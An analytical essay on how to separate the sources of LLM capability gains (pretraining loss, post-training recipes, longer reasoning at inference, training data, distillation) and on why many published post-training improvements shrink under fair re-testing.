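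*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for the change in tokenizer by multiplying the new model's log-perplexity by the number of tokens the new tokenizer produces, then dividing by the number the old one produces from the same text. This puts the new model on the old scale. A score of 0.91 becomes about 0.86 if the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, and about 0.82 if it produces 10% fewer. A score of 0.82 would be a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 was on GPT-3.5, even though the uncorrected chart would show a flat line.

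Outsiders can't make the correction because they would have to count the tokens in OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores on the chart, and this comparison probably avoids the problem because OpenAI released both models after it changed the tokenizer. Their similar scores make it more believable that finished models can improve a lot without much change in loss, but they don't show how GPT-5.2's base compares with GPT-4's.

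Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Because the code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorized it. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who call the internal codebase their best held-out test.

But a base model could learn much more about chemistry, or about languages other than English, without predicting code much better. The benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many subjects, so part of the 28-point rise could come from improvements in pretraining that the chart doesn't show. The chart could also overstate those improvements if OpenAI put more code into its newer training data, because the loss on code would then have fallen faster than the models improved in general. OpenAI warns that predicting code is a poor guide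 to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it used little test data. Every model predicts the same text, so some of the random error should cancel out when we compare two models, but a systematic problem such as a change of tokenizer would remain.

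Two base models with the same loss may respond differently to RL. In the chess experiments, the number of pretraining tokens affected the speed of improvement as well as the loss. A later base model could match GPT-4's loss with fewer parameters and more training text, and then gain more from each increase in RL compute. If so, some of the improvement that Mowshowitz credits to post-training would depend on a change in pretraining that wouldn't appear on a chart of loss.

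Pretraining methods could also have improved even if the line is flat. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, pretraining would be ten times more efficient, but the line would stay flat because OpenAI had used the better methods to make its base model cheaper rather than stronger. A cheaper model can also generate more rollouts during RL and longer answers afterwards for the same money. Mowshowitz's argument is about where the rise in capability came from. Comparing the gains in efficiency would also require knowing how much compute was used for each base model.

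The finished models also used more inference compute. GPT-5.2 can reason at length before it answers, while GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so the 28 points include the effect of longer reasoning as well as better training.

Post-training and longer thinking together are still the most likely explanation for most of the rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ho and Berg's estimates, which use a different method, support this conclusion. But the chart doesn't justify saying "almost entirely", because the change of tokenizer alone could hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

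Pachocki attributes much more of the gain to pretraining. In his view, pretraining creates a model's abilities and post-training brings them out. He writes that GPT-4 was good enough to use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop that ability further and build reasoning models. His account can be true even if Mowshowitz is right about the years after GPT-4, because a base model may have to reach a certain quality before a recipe works, and better recipes may then produce most of the gains for several years. In the table of four combinations, the new recipe would then do much more for the new base model than for the old one.

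Pachocki also links the recent breakthroughs in mathematics to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz replies that the lower loss need not have caused the breakthroughs, because everything keeps improving over time and the two may have arrived together. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers therefore can't use a fall in loss to work out how much of a later gain in mathematics came from the base model and how much from RL.

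The comparison becomes much harder after GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.3 onwards, so both pretraining and post-training have changed since then. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. An analyst who credited all of the 2026 improvement to post-training would therefore overstate post-training progress, perhaps by a lot.

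Comparing base models across companies could help. Mowshowitz reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. Suleyman puts that in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead.

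MAI-2 and Sol have similar loss, which makes them a promising pair for comparing post-training recipes. Researchers would need each model's RL compute, its number of pretraining tokens, and benchmark scores measured with the same limit on thinking. They could then estimate how much the recipes differ, and differences between the base models would distort that estimate far less than in a comparison between GPT-4 and a model from 2026.

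## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking at answer time?

In the best-studied case, most of the gain from reasoning training came with much longer answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used no more tokens than its predecessor, it scored only 4 to 9 points higher. But reinforcement learning (RL) also taught the model to use the extra length, so the gain can't be divided cleanly between training and inference compute.

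If rollouts that check their own work succeed more often, RL teaches the model to check its work, and its answers grow longer. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that making failed rollouts less likely also moves a model away from short failures and towards longer searches. When they switched off this part of the update, answers were shorter and less varied.

In Epoch AI's test runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even without its "extended thinking" mode. Turning that mode on multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike training, which Anthropic paid for once, the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

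### Comparing the two Claude models at equal length

Ho and Berg estimated a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain from reasoning and credited about half of it to training and half to longer thinking. They measured the effect of training by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. Even in that mode, it wrote longer answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their estimate of the training effect includes the effect of some extra inference compute.

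In October 2025, Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below the line at its own answer length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
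| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

The last column shows how much of the improvement requires extra tokens on every answer. It doesn't show what longer thinking would have achieved without RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained very little from 30 times as many tokens, because nobody had trained it to use them. The figures also come from a single pair of models, and Ord, like Ho and Berg, had to assume that Anthropic built one from the other.

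Another rough check suggests that longer thinking is worth about as much as Ho and Berg's whole tenfold gain. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and compared how many inference tokens they needed to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million rather than about 111,000). At that rate, thinking for 30 times as long improves scores as much as using almost 20 times the training compute. (Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference in tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which would lower the estimate to about 11 times the training compute.) However, the rate comes from the best-scoring models in each group, and it may not hold for a model that hasn't learned to reason at length.

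### What OpenAI's charts suggest about more RL

OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares their slopes. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic axis covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

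The 10,000 is a round number. If 100 times as much RL adds exactly 33 points, adding 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much. But a later OpenAI chart supports the general pattern. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits his estimate because o3 had about ten times as much RL. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks, but this doesn't test the estimate because Ord doesn't know how much RL compute OpenAI used for it.

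Ord concludes that RL can bring few further gains without a large increase in total training compute, because RL is no longer a tiny share of that total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in RL compute makes the total 5.5 times as large. He therefore expects most further gains from this approach to require longer thinking.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts the 10,000x figure because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the axes, and because better recipes can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's on comparable benchmarks.

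The missing axis numbers are the least serious problem, because Ord needs only the ratio between the two ends of each axis, and OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers that confirms the factor of 100. The small number of data points is a fair objection. Answers may also have grown longer during RL, in which case even the RL chart includes some gain from extra inference.

The objection about recipes is the most important for measuring algorithmic progress. If a new recipe doubled the RL slope, the same 60 points would take 100 times as much RL compute rather than 10,000 times. The ScaleRL runs show that the slope can change a lot with the recipe, but they were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they don't show that OpenAI has doubled its slope. Ord's estimate is reasonable evidence about how more RL affected the scores of OpenAI's early reasoning models on one mathematics contest,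 but it can't be used to measure how fast RL methods are improving.

### Choosing a budget for the comparison

The obvious way to separate better training from longer thinking is to compare models at the same token limit. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares two RL recipes, CARE and GRPO, on three sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning limited to five lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. CARE mostly matches or beats GRPO when the limit is tight, but its lead tends to shrink as the limit rises. On the 2026 HMMT mathematics contest, though, it stays ahead at every limit.

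The number of attempts matters as well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after RL on MATH-500, using 24 different ways of sampling answers. With one attempt per problem, the original model never matched the trained one. With 16 attempts, it matched or beat the trained model under 13 of the 24 settings. (These are pass@k scores, so the extra attempts help a user only if something can pick out the right answer.)

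Two models given the same token limit can use very different numbers of tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests six reasoning models whose average use without a tight limit ranges from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Under tighter limits, the more concise models tend to lose less accuracy. A limit of 8,000 tokens would let Gemini 3 Flash finish most of its answers but cut off many of Qwen 3.6 Plus's, so the result would partly measure how concise each model is.

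Plotting the full curve of score against tokens avoids relying on a single token limit. Suppose an old and a new model share a base model and have the following scores.

| Tokens per answer | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

If the developer reports the old model's score at 10,000 tokens and the new model's at 100,000, 20 points of the 30-point improvement come from longer answers. The token budget also changes the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old recipe adds 10 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute, whatever the number of tokens. For the same two models, the new recipe's gain is then 10x at 100,000 tokens, where it leads by 10 points, and 1,000x at a million, where it leads by 30.

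*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured curves like these for three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave every model the same tools and instructions. They also let models submit answers repeatedly and replace earlier work with a summary when it became too long. The next table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets evaluators typically use.

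| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
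| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right or, for HealthBench, how well it scored, and users usually can't give such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Still, the results show that a budget can be more than enough for one benchmark and much too small for another.

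Equal token counts can also mean different amounts of compute, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of running a whole benchmark, since a reasoning model can be cheaper per token but cost more overall. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

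The price of using a model doesn't isolate the effect of better post-training, because it also depends on chips, the software that runs the model and companies' profit margins. Compute used per task would be a better measure for comparing post-training recipes, but outsiders usually can't calculate it because companies rarely publish the size of their models.

### Thinking for longer than in training

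The old model in the example stops improving at 100,000 tokens, while the new one continues. Tillman argues in the essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026) that this difference should be measured separately. Some models benefit from more thinking only up to the amount they used in training, while others keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

Tillman sets the boundary at an amount N such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each, so that a few unusually long rollouts don't decide which kind a model is. One can then measure how far past N extra compute still helps, and how much of the earlier rate of improvement remains. If the trend below N predicts another 20 points and the model gains 10, it has kept half the rate. In the example, if N is 100,000 tokens for both models, the old model keeps none of its rate past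 N, and the new one keeps all of it up to at least 10 times N.

Tillman puts o1 and R1 in the group that stops at N. In 2025, Setlur and colleagues found the same limitation in several open models, which gained virtually nothing on AIME 2025 when the budget rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The length limit during RL helps explain this. A rollout earns a reward only if it finishes within the limit, so the model learns to stop in time. If it continues past that limit, it has to work from a much longer text than any it saw in RL, and often starts repeating itself.

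*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a model to reason for much longer than the length used in training. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a short summary, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary, so each round stays within the training length. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained to work this way, reached nearly 70% on the November 2025 HMMT contest with about half a million tokens.

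They also tested the method without the extra training. The original model scored 39.8% with 16,000 tokens. With repeated summaries and a budget of 192,000 tokens, it scored 56.7%, and the trained model scored 66.3% with the same budget. Of the 26.5-point improvement, 16.9 points therefore required no extra training. The trained model's lead grew with the budget, so a test with a small budget would have understated the benefit of the training.

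A fixed token budget can distort the measured rate of progress in the same way. If newer models can use more tokens than older ones, a budget that was large enough for the older models will hide some of the improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take to do it, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

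AISI measured how larger token budgets affect models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

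This is good evidence that the budget affects the measured rate, but it doesn't show how much of the faster progress came from post-training, because developers also improved their base models over the same period. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the gain comes from models thinking for longer than they did in training, because companies don't publish how much compute they use per training task.

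It is also uncertain whether newer models generally gain more from each extra token. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher at a given budget and can usually benefit from larger ones, but saw no consistent change in the gain per token. That analysis combines published results from many different models, whereas McFadyen and colleagues tested every model in the same way, so their results deserve more weight. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving at larger ones.

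AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding the point at which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. That budget will probably have to rise as models improve. Researchers would then need to retest older models with the larger budget to measure progress over several years.

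## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Better data probably accounts for much of the progress in post-training, but nobody has published the experiment that would show how much. In one set of small experiments, correcting the answers to the training problems raised scores more than switching to a newer algorithm did. Other researchers kept the problems the same and still got large gains from changing the algorithm. Data's share also depends on which changes count as data and which count as algorithm, and researchers classify them differently.

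### What counts as data?

DAPO, an openly published RL recipe from 2025, drops any problem that the model solves in every rollout or in none. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this filter as a choice of data, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) treats it as part of the algorithm. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the filter is a step in the training program that decides which problems the model learns from.

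Other parts of a recipe are just as hard to classify. An RL environment combines a task, which looks like data, with a checker, which is often a program. A reasoning trace from a stronger model also looks like data, but its quality depends on the method that produced it.

Even a grading error can come from either the data or the software. Zhu and Kang examined a set of mathematics problems that Shao and colleagues had deliberately paired with wrong answers for their work on spurious rewards, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. In some cases the original answer key had listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise a right answer in an unusual format. Both errors had the same effect on training, although the first is an error in the data and the second is an error in the software.

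The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel uses the broadest definition of "data" in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He describes RL as a way to make synthetic data, in which the developer uses compute to generate attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict them. By that definition, nearly every improvement in RL counts as an improvement in data.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on whether data filtering counts as part of the algorithm. Suppose a developer makes three changes in a year and their gains multiply. A new training objective gives 1.5x, a filter like DAPO's gives 2x, and new environments give 3x, for a total of 9x. If the filter counts as part of the algorithm, algorithms and data each improved 3x that year. If it counts as data, algorithms improved only 1.5x and data improved 6x. The difference matters to a forecaster who expects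 good data to run short, because they need to know how much of the gain came from data.

One workable rule is to count as data everything a developer could hand over as files before training starts, including problems, environments, written traces and graders. The algorithm is then whatever the training program does with those files, so researchers know exactly what to swap in an experiment. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and reports, also counts graders as data. The rule is still arbitrary in places. DAPO's filter counts as an algorithm because it removes problems during training, but a developer who removes the same problems beforehand has changed the data.

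### The case for data, and its weak points

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came mostly from data. Millidge is the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and he argues from experience rather than measurements. He thinks few recent changes in method have had a massive effect, with the main exception being RL with checkable rewards. He believes this also depended on data, because RL can start only when a model already succeeds often enough to earn some reward.

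His most striking example is Alibaba's Qwen3. He calls its architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Meta's much older Llama 2, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He credits the difference almost entirely to larger datasets that are closer to the tasks people care about and test. Training on tasks that resemble a test can also raise the score more than it raises the underlying ability. But the comparison covers pre-training and post-training together. Qwen3 also went through RL for reasoning, which came after Llama 2, so we can't tell from this example how much of the post-training gain came from data.

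Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion when he wrote, and he believes most of it came from large AI companies. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments. Some of these environments are close copies of real websites, such as Airbnb or Amazon, where models can practise using a browser.

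These sums show that companies expect data to help, but they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from data. A change to the training objective may cost very little and help a lot. Companies also spend much more on compute than on data, as Millidge acknowledges. But payments to suppliers leave out much of the work on data. When a company's own researchers find a better way to filter existing problems, the cost appears under salaries and compute.

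Patel also argues that data must drive most progress, since weaker developers would otherwise find it harder to catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy its training tricks that way.

When a rival catches up quickly by training on a leading model's answers, this shows that the model's abilities are easy to copy, but it is little evidence of how the leading company produced them. A student model learns from its teacher's answers however the teacher became good. If the leading company gained ten points from a better algorithm, a rival could still copy some of those points by training on the model's answers.

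The best evidence that better algorithms account for some of the gain comes from experiments that keep the problems fixed. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling of their early RL recipe with higher numerical precision and with a different training objective. The mathematics problems stayed the same, so better data can't explain either gain. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, which is also hard to explain by better data.

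### Changing one thing at a time

Zhu and Kang kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, once on correct answers and once on answers they had confirmed were all wrong. With the wrong answers, accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on AMC, an easier contest.

They then made half the answers wrong and tried five newer algorithms, including DAPO. None was consistently better than GRPO on the same flawed data, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than GRPO trained on correct answers. But few developers go from a half-wrong dataset to a perfect one, so the experiment measures how much damage bad data does rather than how much progress better data has brought.

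Zhu and Kang also ran a more realistic test, with naturally occurring errors. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. They took 600 of its training examples, found errors in 372 and corrected them. They then trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original examples. Both versions used the same sample of questions, so this is good evidence that correcting an existing dataset can help a lot, at least when it has many errors.

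The type of problem can matter as much as the accuracy of the answers. In the logic experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on problems with richer rules improved the same model's benchmark scores far more than training on problems with simple rules.

Using the same problems differently seems to help much less. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO on 15,000 problems, divided equally among mathematics, logic and science, and its average score on 12 benchmarks rose by 7.76 points. They then tried 11 ways of selecting or weighting rollouts, or changing the mix of subjects during training. One was a stricter version of DAPO's filter. They ran each method 12 times with different random seeds, and none produced an improvement distinguishable from zero.

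This careful negative result covers ways of using a given set of problems, but not new or better problems, because every method drew on the same 15,000. It also shows why the definition of data matters. Someone who counts DAPO's filter as data could cite Liang and colleagues as evidence that better data hardly helps, while the BIRD experiment suggests it helps a great deal.

The reverse experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the algorithm. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares four algorithms on one training set, using a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their average scores on six mathematics tests range only from 47.7% to 50.3%, but the number of rollouts varies far more. DAPO needed 7.6 million to reach 47.7%, while AR3PO needed 2.5 million to reach 48.9%. AR3PO is therefore three times as efficient in rollouts, although its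 lead of about one point in score is within the margin of error.

For fine-tuning on examples, *OpenThoughts* (2025) separately tests choices about data, such as the source of the questions, the filter and the model that writes the answers. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies data recipes for models that act as agents. LIMO (2025) uses a very small set of carefully chosen examples. According to Li and colleagues, hundreds or thousands of examples can be enough in such projects if the base model already has the skill. A tiny dataset can therefore appear very efficient when most of the ability came from pretraining.

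These experiments can't be combined to calculate what percentage of the gain comes from data and what percentage comes from algorithms. Each researcher chose how large a change to test, and correcting 62% of a dataset isn't comparable to replacing one version of GRPO with another. A fair comparison would use the data and algorithms that a developer had in two different years.

### Do data and algorithms improve different things?

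Li and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. They use the formula from the ScaleRL experiments to ask whether each choice mainly changes the ceiling or how efficiently the model approaches it. The next table shows their answers.

| What the developer changes | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and how they are filtered | Direct | Indirect |
| Environments | Direct | Indirect |
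| Training objective and limits on each update | Indirect | Direct |
| How often the model reuses the same data | Indirect | Direct |
| How the model searches for answers | Indirect | Direct |
| Updates to the grader | Direct | Direct |

Data generally determines the best performance a model can reach, while the algorithm determines how quickly training gets it there. If this pattern were reliable, it would explain why progress from data is especially hard to express as a rate, since a compute-equivalent gain is undefined when no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the new one.

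The AR3PO result fits the pattern, because the algorithm saved many rollouts without changing the score much. Khatri and colleagues' results are an exception, because they found higher ceilings from changes to numerical precision and the training objective, which Li and colleagues list mainly under efficiency. The survey is also inconsistent about search, which its table lists under efficiency but its text includes among the choices that can raise the ceiling.

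Li and colleagues did not rerun the experiments, and they say their sources can't establish a ranking of causes. The table is therefore more useful as a list of what developers should disclose than as a way to divide a gain among its causes. A researcher who sees a higher ceiling can't assume that better data caused it.

### Filling in all four combinations

To separate the effects of data and algorithms, a developer needs to test every combination of old and new versions, as with base models and recipes. Suppose the base model and training compute stay the same, and the scores are as follows:

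| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 52 |
| New algorithm | 44 | 62 |

The total improvement is 22 points. The new algorithm adds 4 points with the old data and 10 with the new data. The new data adds 12 points with the old algorithm and 18 with the new one. If the two changes worked independently, the final score would be 40 + 4 + 12, or 56. The other 6 points appear only when the developer makes both changes. This could happen if the new problems need very long rollouts, which make the old algorithm unstable.

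The usual compromise is to average over the two possible orders, which gives 7 points to the algorithm and 15 to the data. Economists and statisticians call this the Shapley value. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms, and found that algorithms had been roughly as important as compute. The averages are convenient because they always add up to the total. But splitting the extra 6 points equally is a convention, and it doesn't predict how much a developer will gain by changing only the algorithm next time.

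The order of the two changes matters even more when we convert points into a rate. Suppose the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, whichever data and algorithm the developer uses. Making the two changes over one year then gives these gains.

| Order | Algorithm | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 4 points, 2.5x | 18 points, 63x |
| Data first | 10 points, 10x | 12 points, 16x |
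| Average of the two | 7 points, 5x | 15 points, 32x |

The total is about 158x in every row, but one analyst could report that algorithms improved 2.5x that year and another could report 10x, both with correct arithmetic.

Public model releases supply only the 40 and the 62. A company has little commercial reason to run its old algorithm on its new data, since it would pay for a full training run and get a worse model. Real releases also change far more than the algorithm and the data. Adding the base model as a third factor gives eight combinations to test, and ten changes give 1,024. Companies do test individual changes in shorter runs, but the results are mostly private, and a short run can miss a difference in the performance ceiling.

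A laboratory that has kept its problems and training code from 2024 could still run the experiment on a small model. Khatri and colleagues used runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to test individual choices. Four runs of that length would take 64,000 GPU-hours, less than their longest single run, although finding good settings for the old algorithm on the new data would require additional compute.

The laboratory would also need a test that doesn't favour either dataset. Liang and colleagues ranked nine training methods by average score on 12 benchmarks, then again on six that were mostly mathematics. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. If the new data contains more mathematics than the old, a mathematics-heavy test will make the data look more important than a broader test would.

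A similar experiment has been run for pretraining. Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's site, reports a version of this. The experimenters chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

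Multiplying those gains gives about 44x. But the experimenters measured a gain of only 1.57x a year from both changes together, or about 15x over six years. Here the two kinds of progress overlapped, whereas in the invented example they reinforced each other. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. However, a sum can fit most combinations well and still be wrong for the newest recipe with the newest data, the combination that determines the yearly rate.

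The result is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small pretraining runs. According to the paper, though, larger models may benefit less from careful filtering, and many recipe changes were valuable because they made very large runs possible. RL could have a similar problem, since an algorithm that stays stable over long runs may show little advantage in a short one. No equivalent grid of experiments exists for post-training, and the pretraining ratio is not a substitute for one.

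*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, also tries to divide up a gain in pretraining. A small open model called nanochat matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. The essay suggests that hardware contributed 6x, better data 8x, better learning algorithms 5x and other engineering 2.5x. These are guesses, and many other sets of four numbers would multiply to 600. Without experiments that test these factors in different combinations, we can't tell from the total which set is right.

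### How distillation hides compute

Reasoning traces from a stronger model take a lot of compute to produce, including the compute used to train that model, so the apparent efficiency of a student model trained on them depends on how much of that compute an analyst counts.

Suppose a developer would need 40 units of compute to reach a certain score with RL alone. Instead, the developer fine-tunes the model on traces from a teacher model and reaches the same score with 2 units. Generating the traces took 3 units, and training the teacher took 100.

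| What the analyst counts | Compute | Apparent gain over RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 2 | 20x |
| The student's training and the traces | 5 | 8x |
| The same, plus a twentieth of the teacher's training | 10 | 4x |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 105 | 0.4x |

The right count depends on whether the developer has to build the teacher and how many students learn from it. A developer who can download the traces for free needs only 2 units, so 20x is the right figure for how much less compute that developer needs to catch up. A company that has to build the teacher first needs 105 units, and if it trains only one student, it would have used less compute with RL alone. Dividing the teacher's compute among twenty students makes sense if twenty students learn from it, but outsiders rarely know how many do.

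Distillation can also make methods appear to improve steadily when they haven't changed. Suppose that a year later another company trains a better teacher just by using more compute. The developer runs the same distillation program, again with 2 units, and the new student reaches a score that would take 120 units with the old RL recipe. The apparent gain has risen from 20x to 60x, so an analyst who counts only the student's training would report that post-training methods improved threefold in a year, even though the improvement came from the teacher's extra compute.

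*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes a similar explanation for the fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, which is about threefold a year by one estimate. The essay attributes most of this fall to small models learning from ever better large ones. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it, and better distillation methods could account for some of the fall.

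*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids the problem by leaving distilled models out of its main estimate. That was easier when distillation was mainly a way to make small, cheap versions of large models. In 2026, Xiaomi and DeepSeek use it as the last stage of training for their main models, so excluding every distilled model would also remove some of the most important training recipes. An analyst who keeps them would need compute figures for all the teacher models, including any that belong to another company.

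## Do published training improvements survive a fair re-test?

Many published training improvements don't survive a fair re-test. When researchers re-tested small open models in 2025, several reported gains shrank to almost nothing. Gains that survive can also overlap, because different techniques often fix the same fault. Outsiders therefore can't estimate progress in post-training simply by multiplying together the gains reported in papers. Ten papers in one year, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3x, would make post-training about 14 times more efficient only if every gain held up and none overlapped.

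### Testing the same models again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) took models that other groups had trained and released and tested them all on mathematics under the same conditions.

They first measured how much a score can change while the model stays the same, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| What they varied | Largest effect on the score |
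|---|---|
| Random seed, which decides the tokens a model happens to draw | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, which sets how random the draws are | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes improbable tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The software result could be due to chance, because it comes from three runs per model and the other model tested scored 26.6% with both programs. Prompt format also mattered, as instruction-tuned models did worse without the chat template used in their training. Many published gains are smaller than these effects, so a group that tests its own model in one setup and copies the baseline score from another can find an improvement that isn't real.

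For the main comparison, the researchers used one type of chip, one program and six benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on the three small contests and three times on the other tests, with the sampling settings that suited it best. Nine of the models came from the same starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Other groups had then trained it further with RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, had improved clearly across the benchmarks. (Two of the others, called L1, had been trained mainly to give shorter answers, so their flat scores aren't a failure.)

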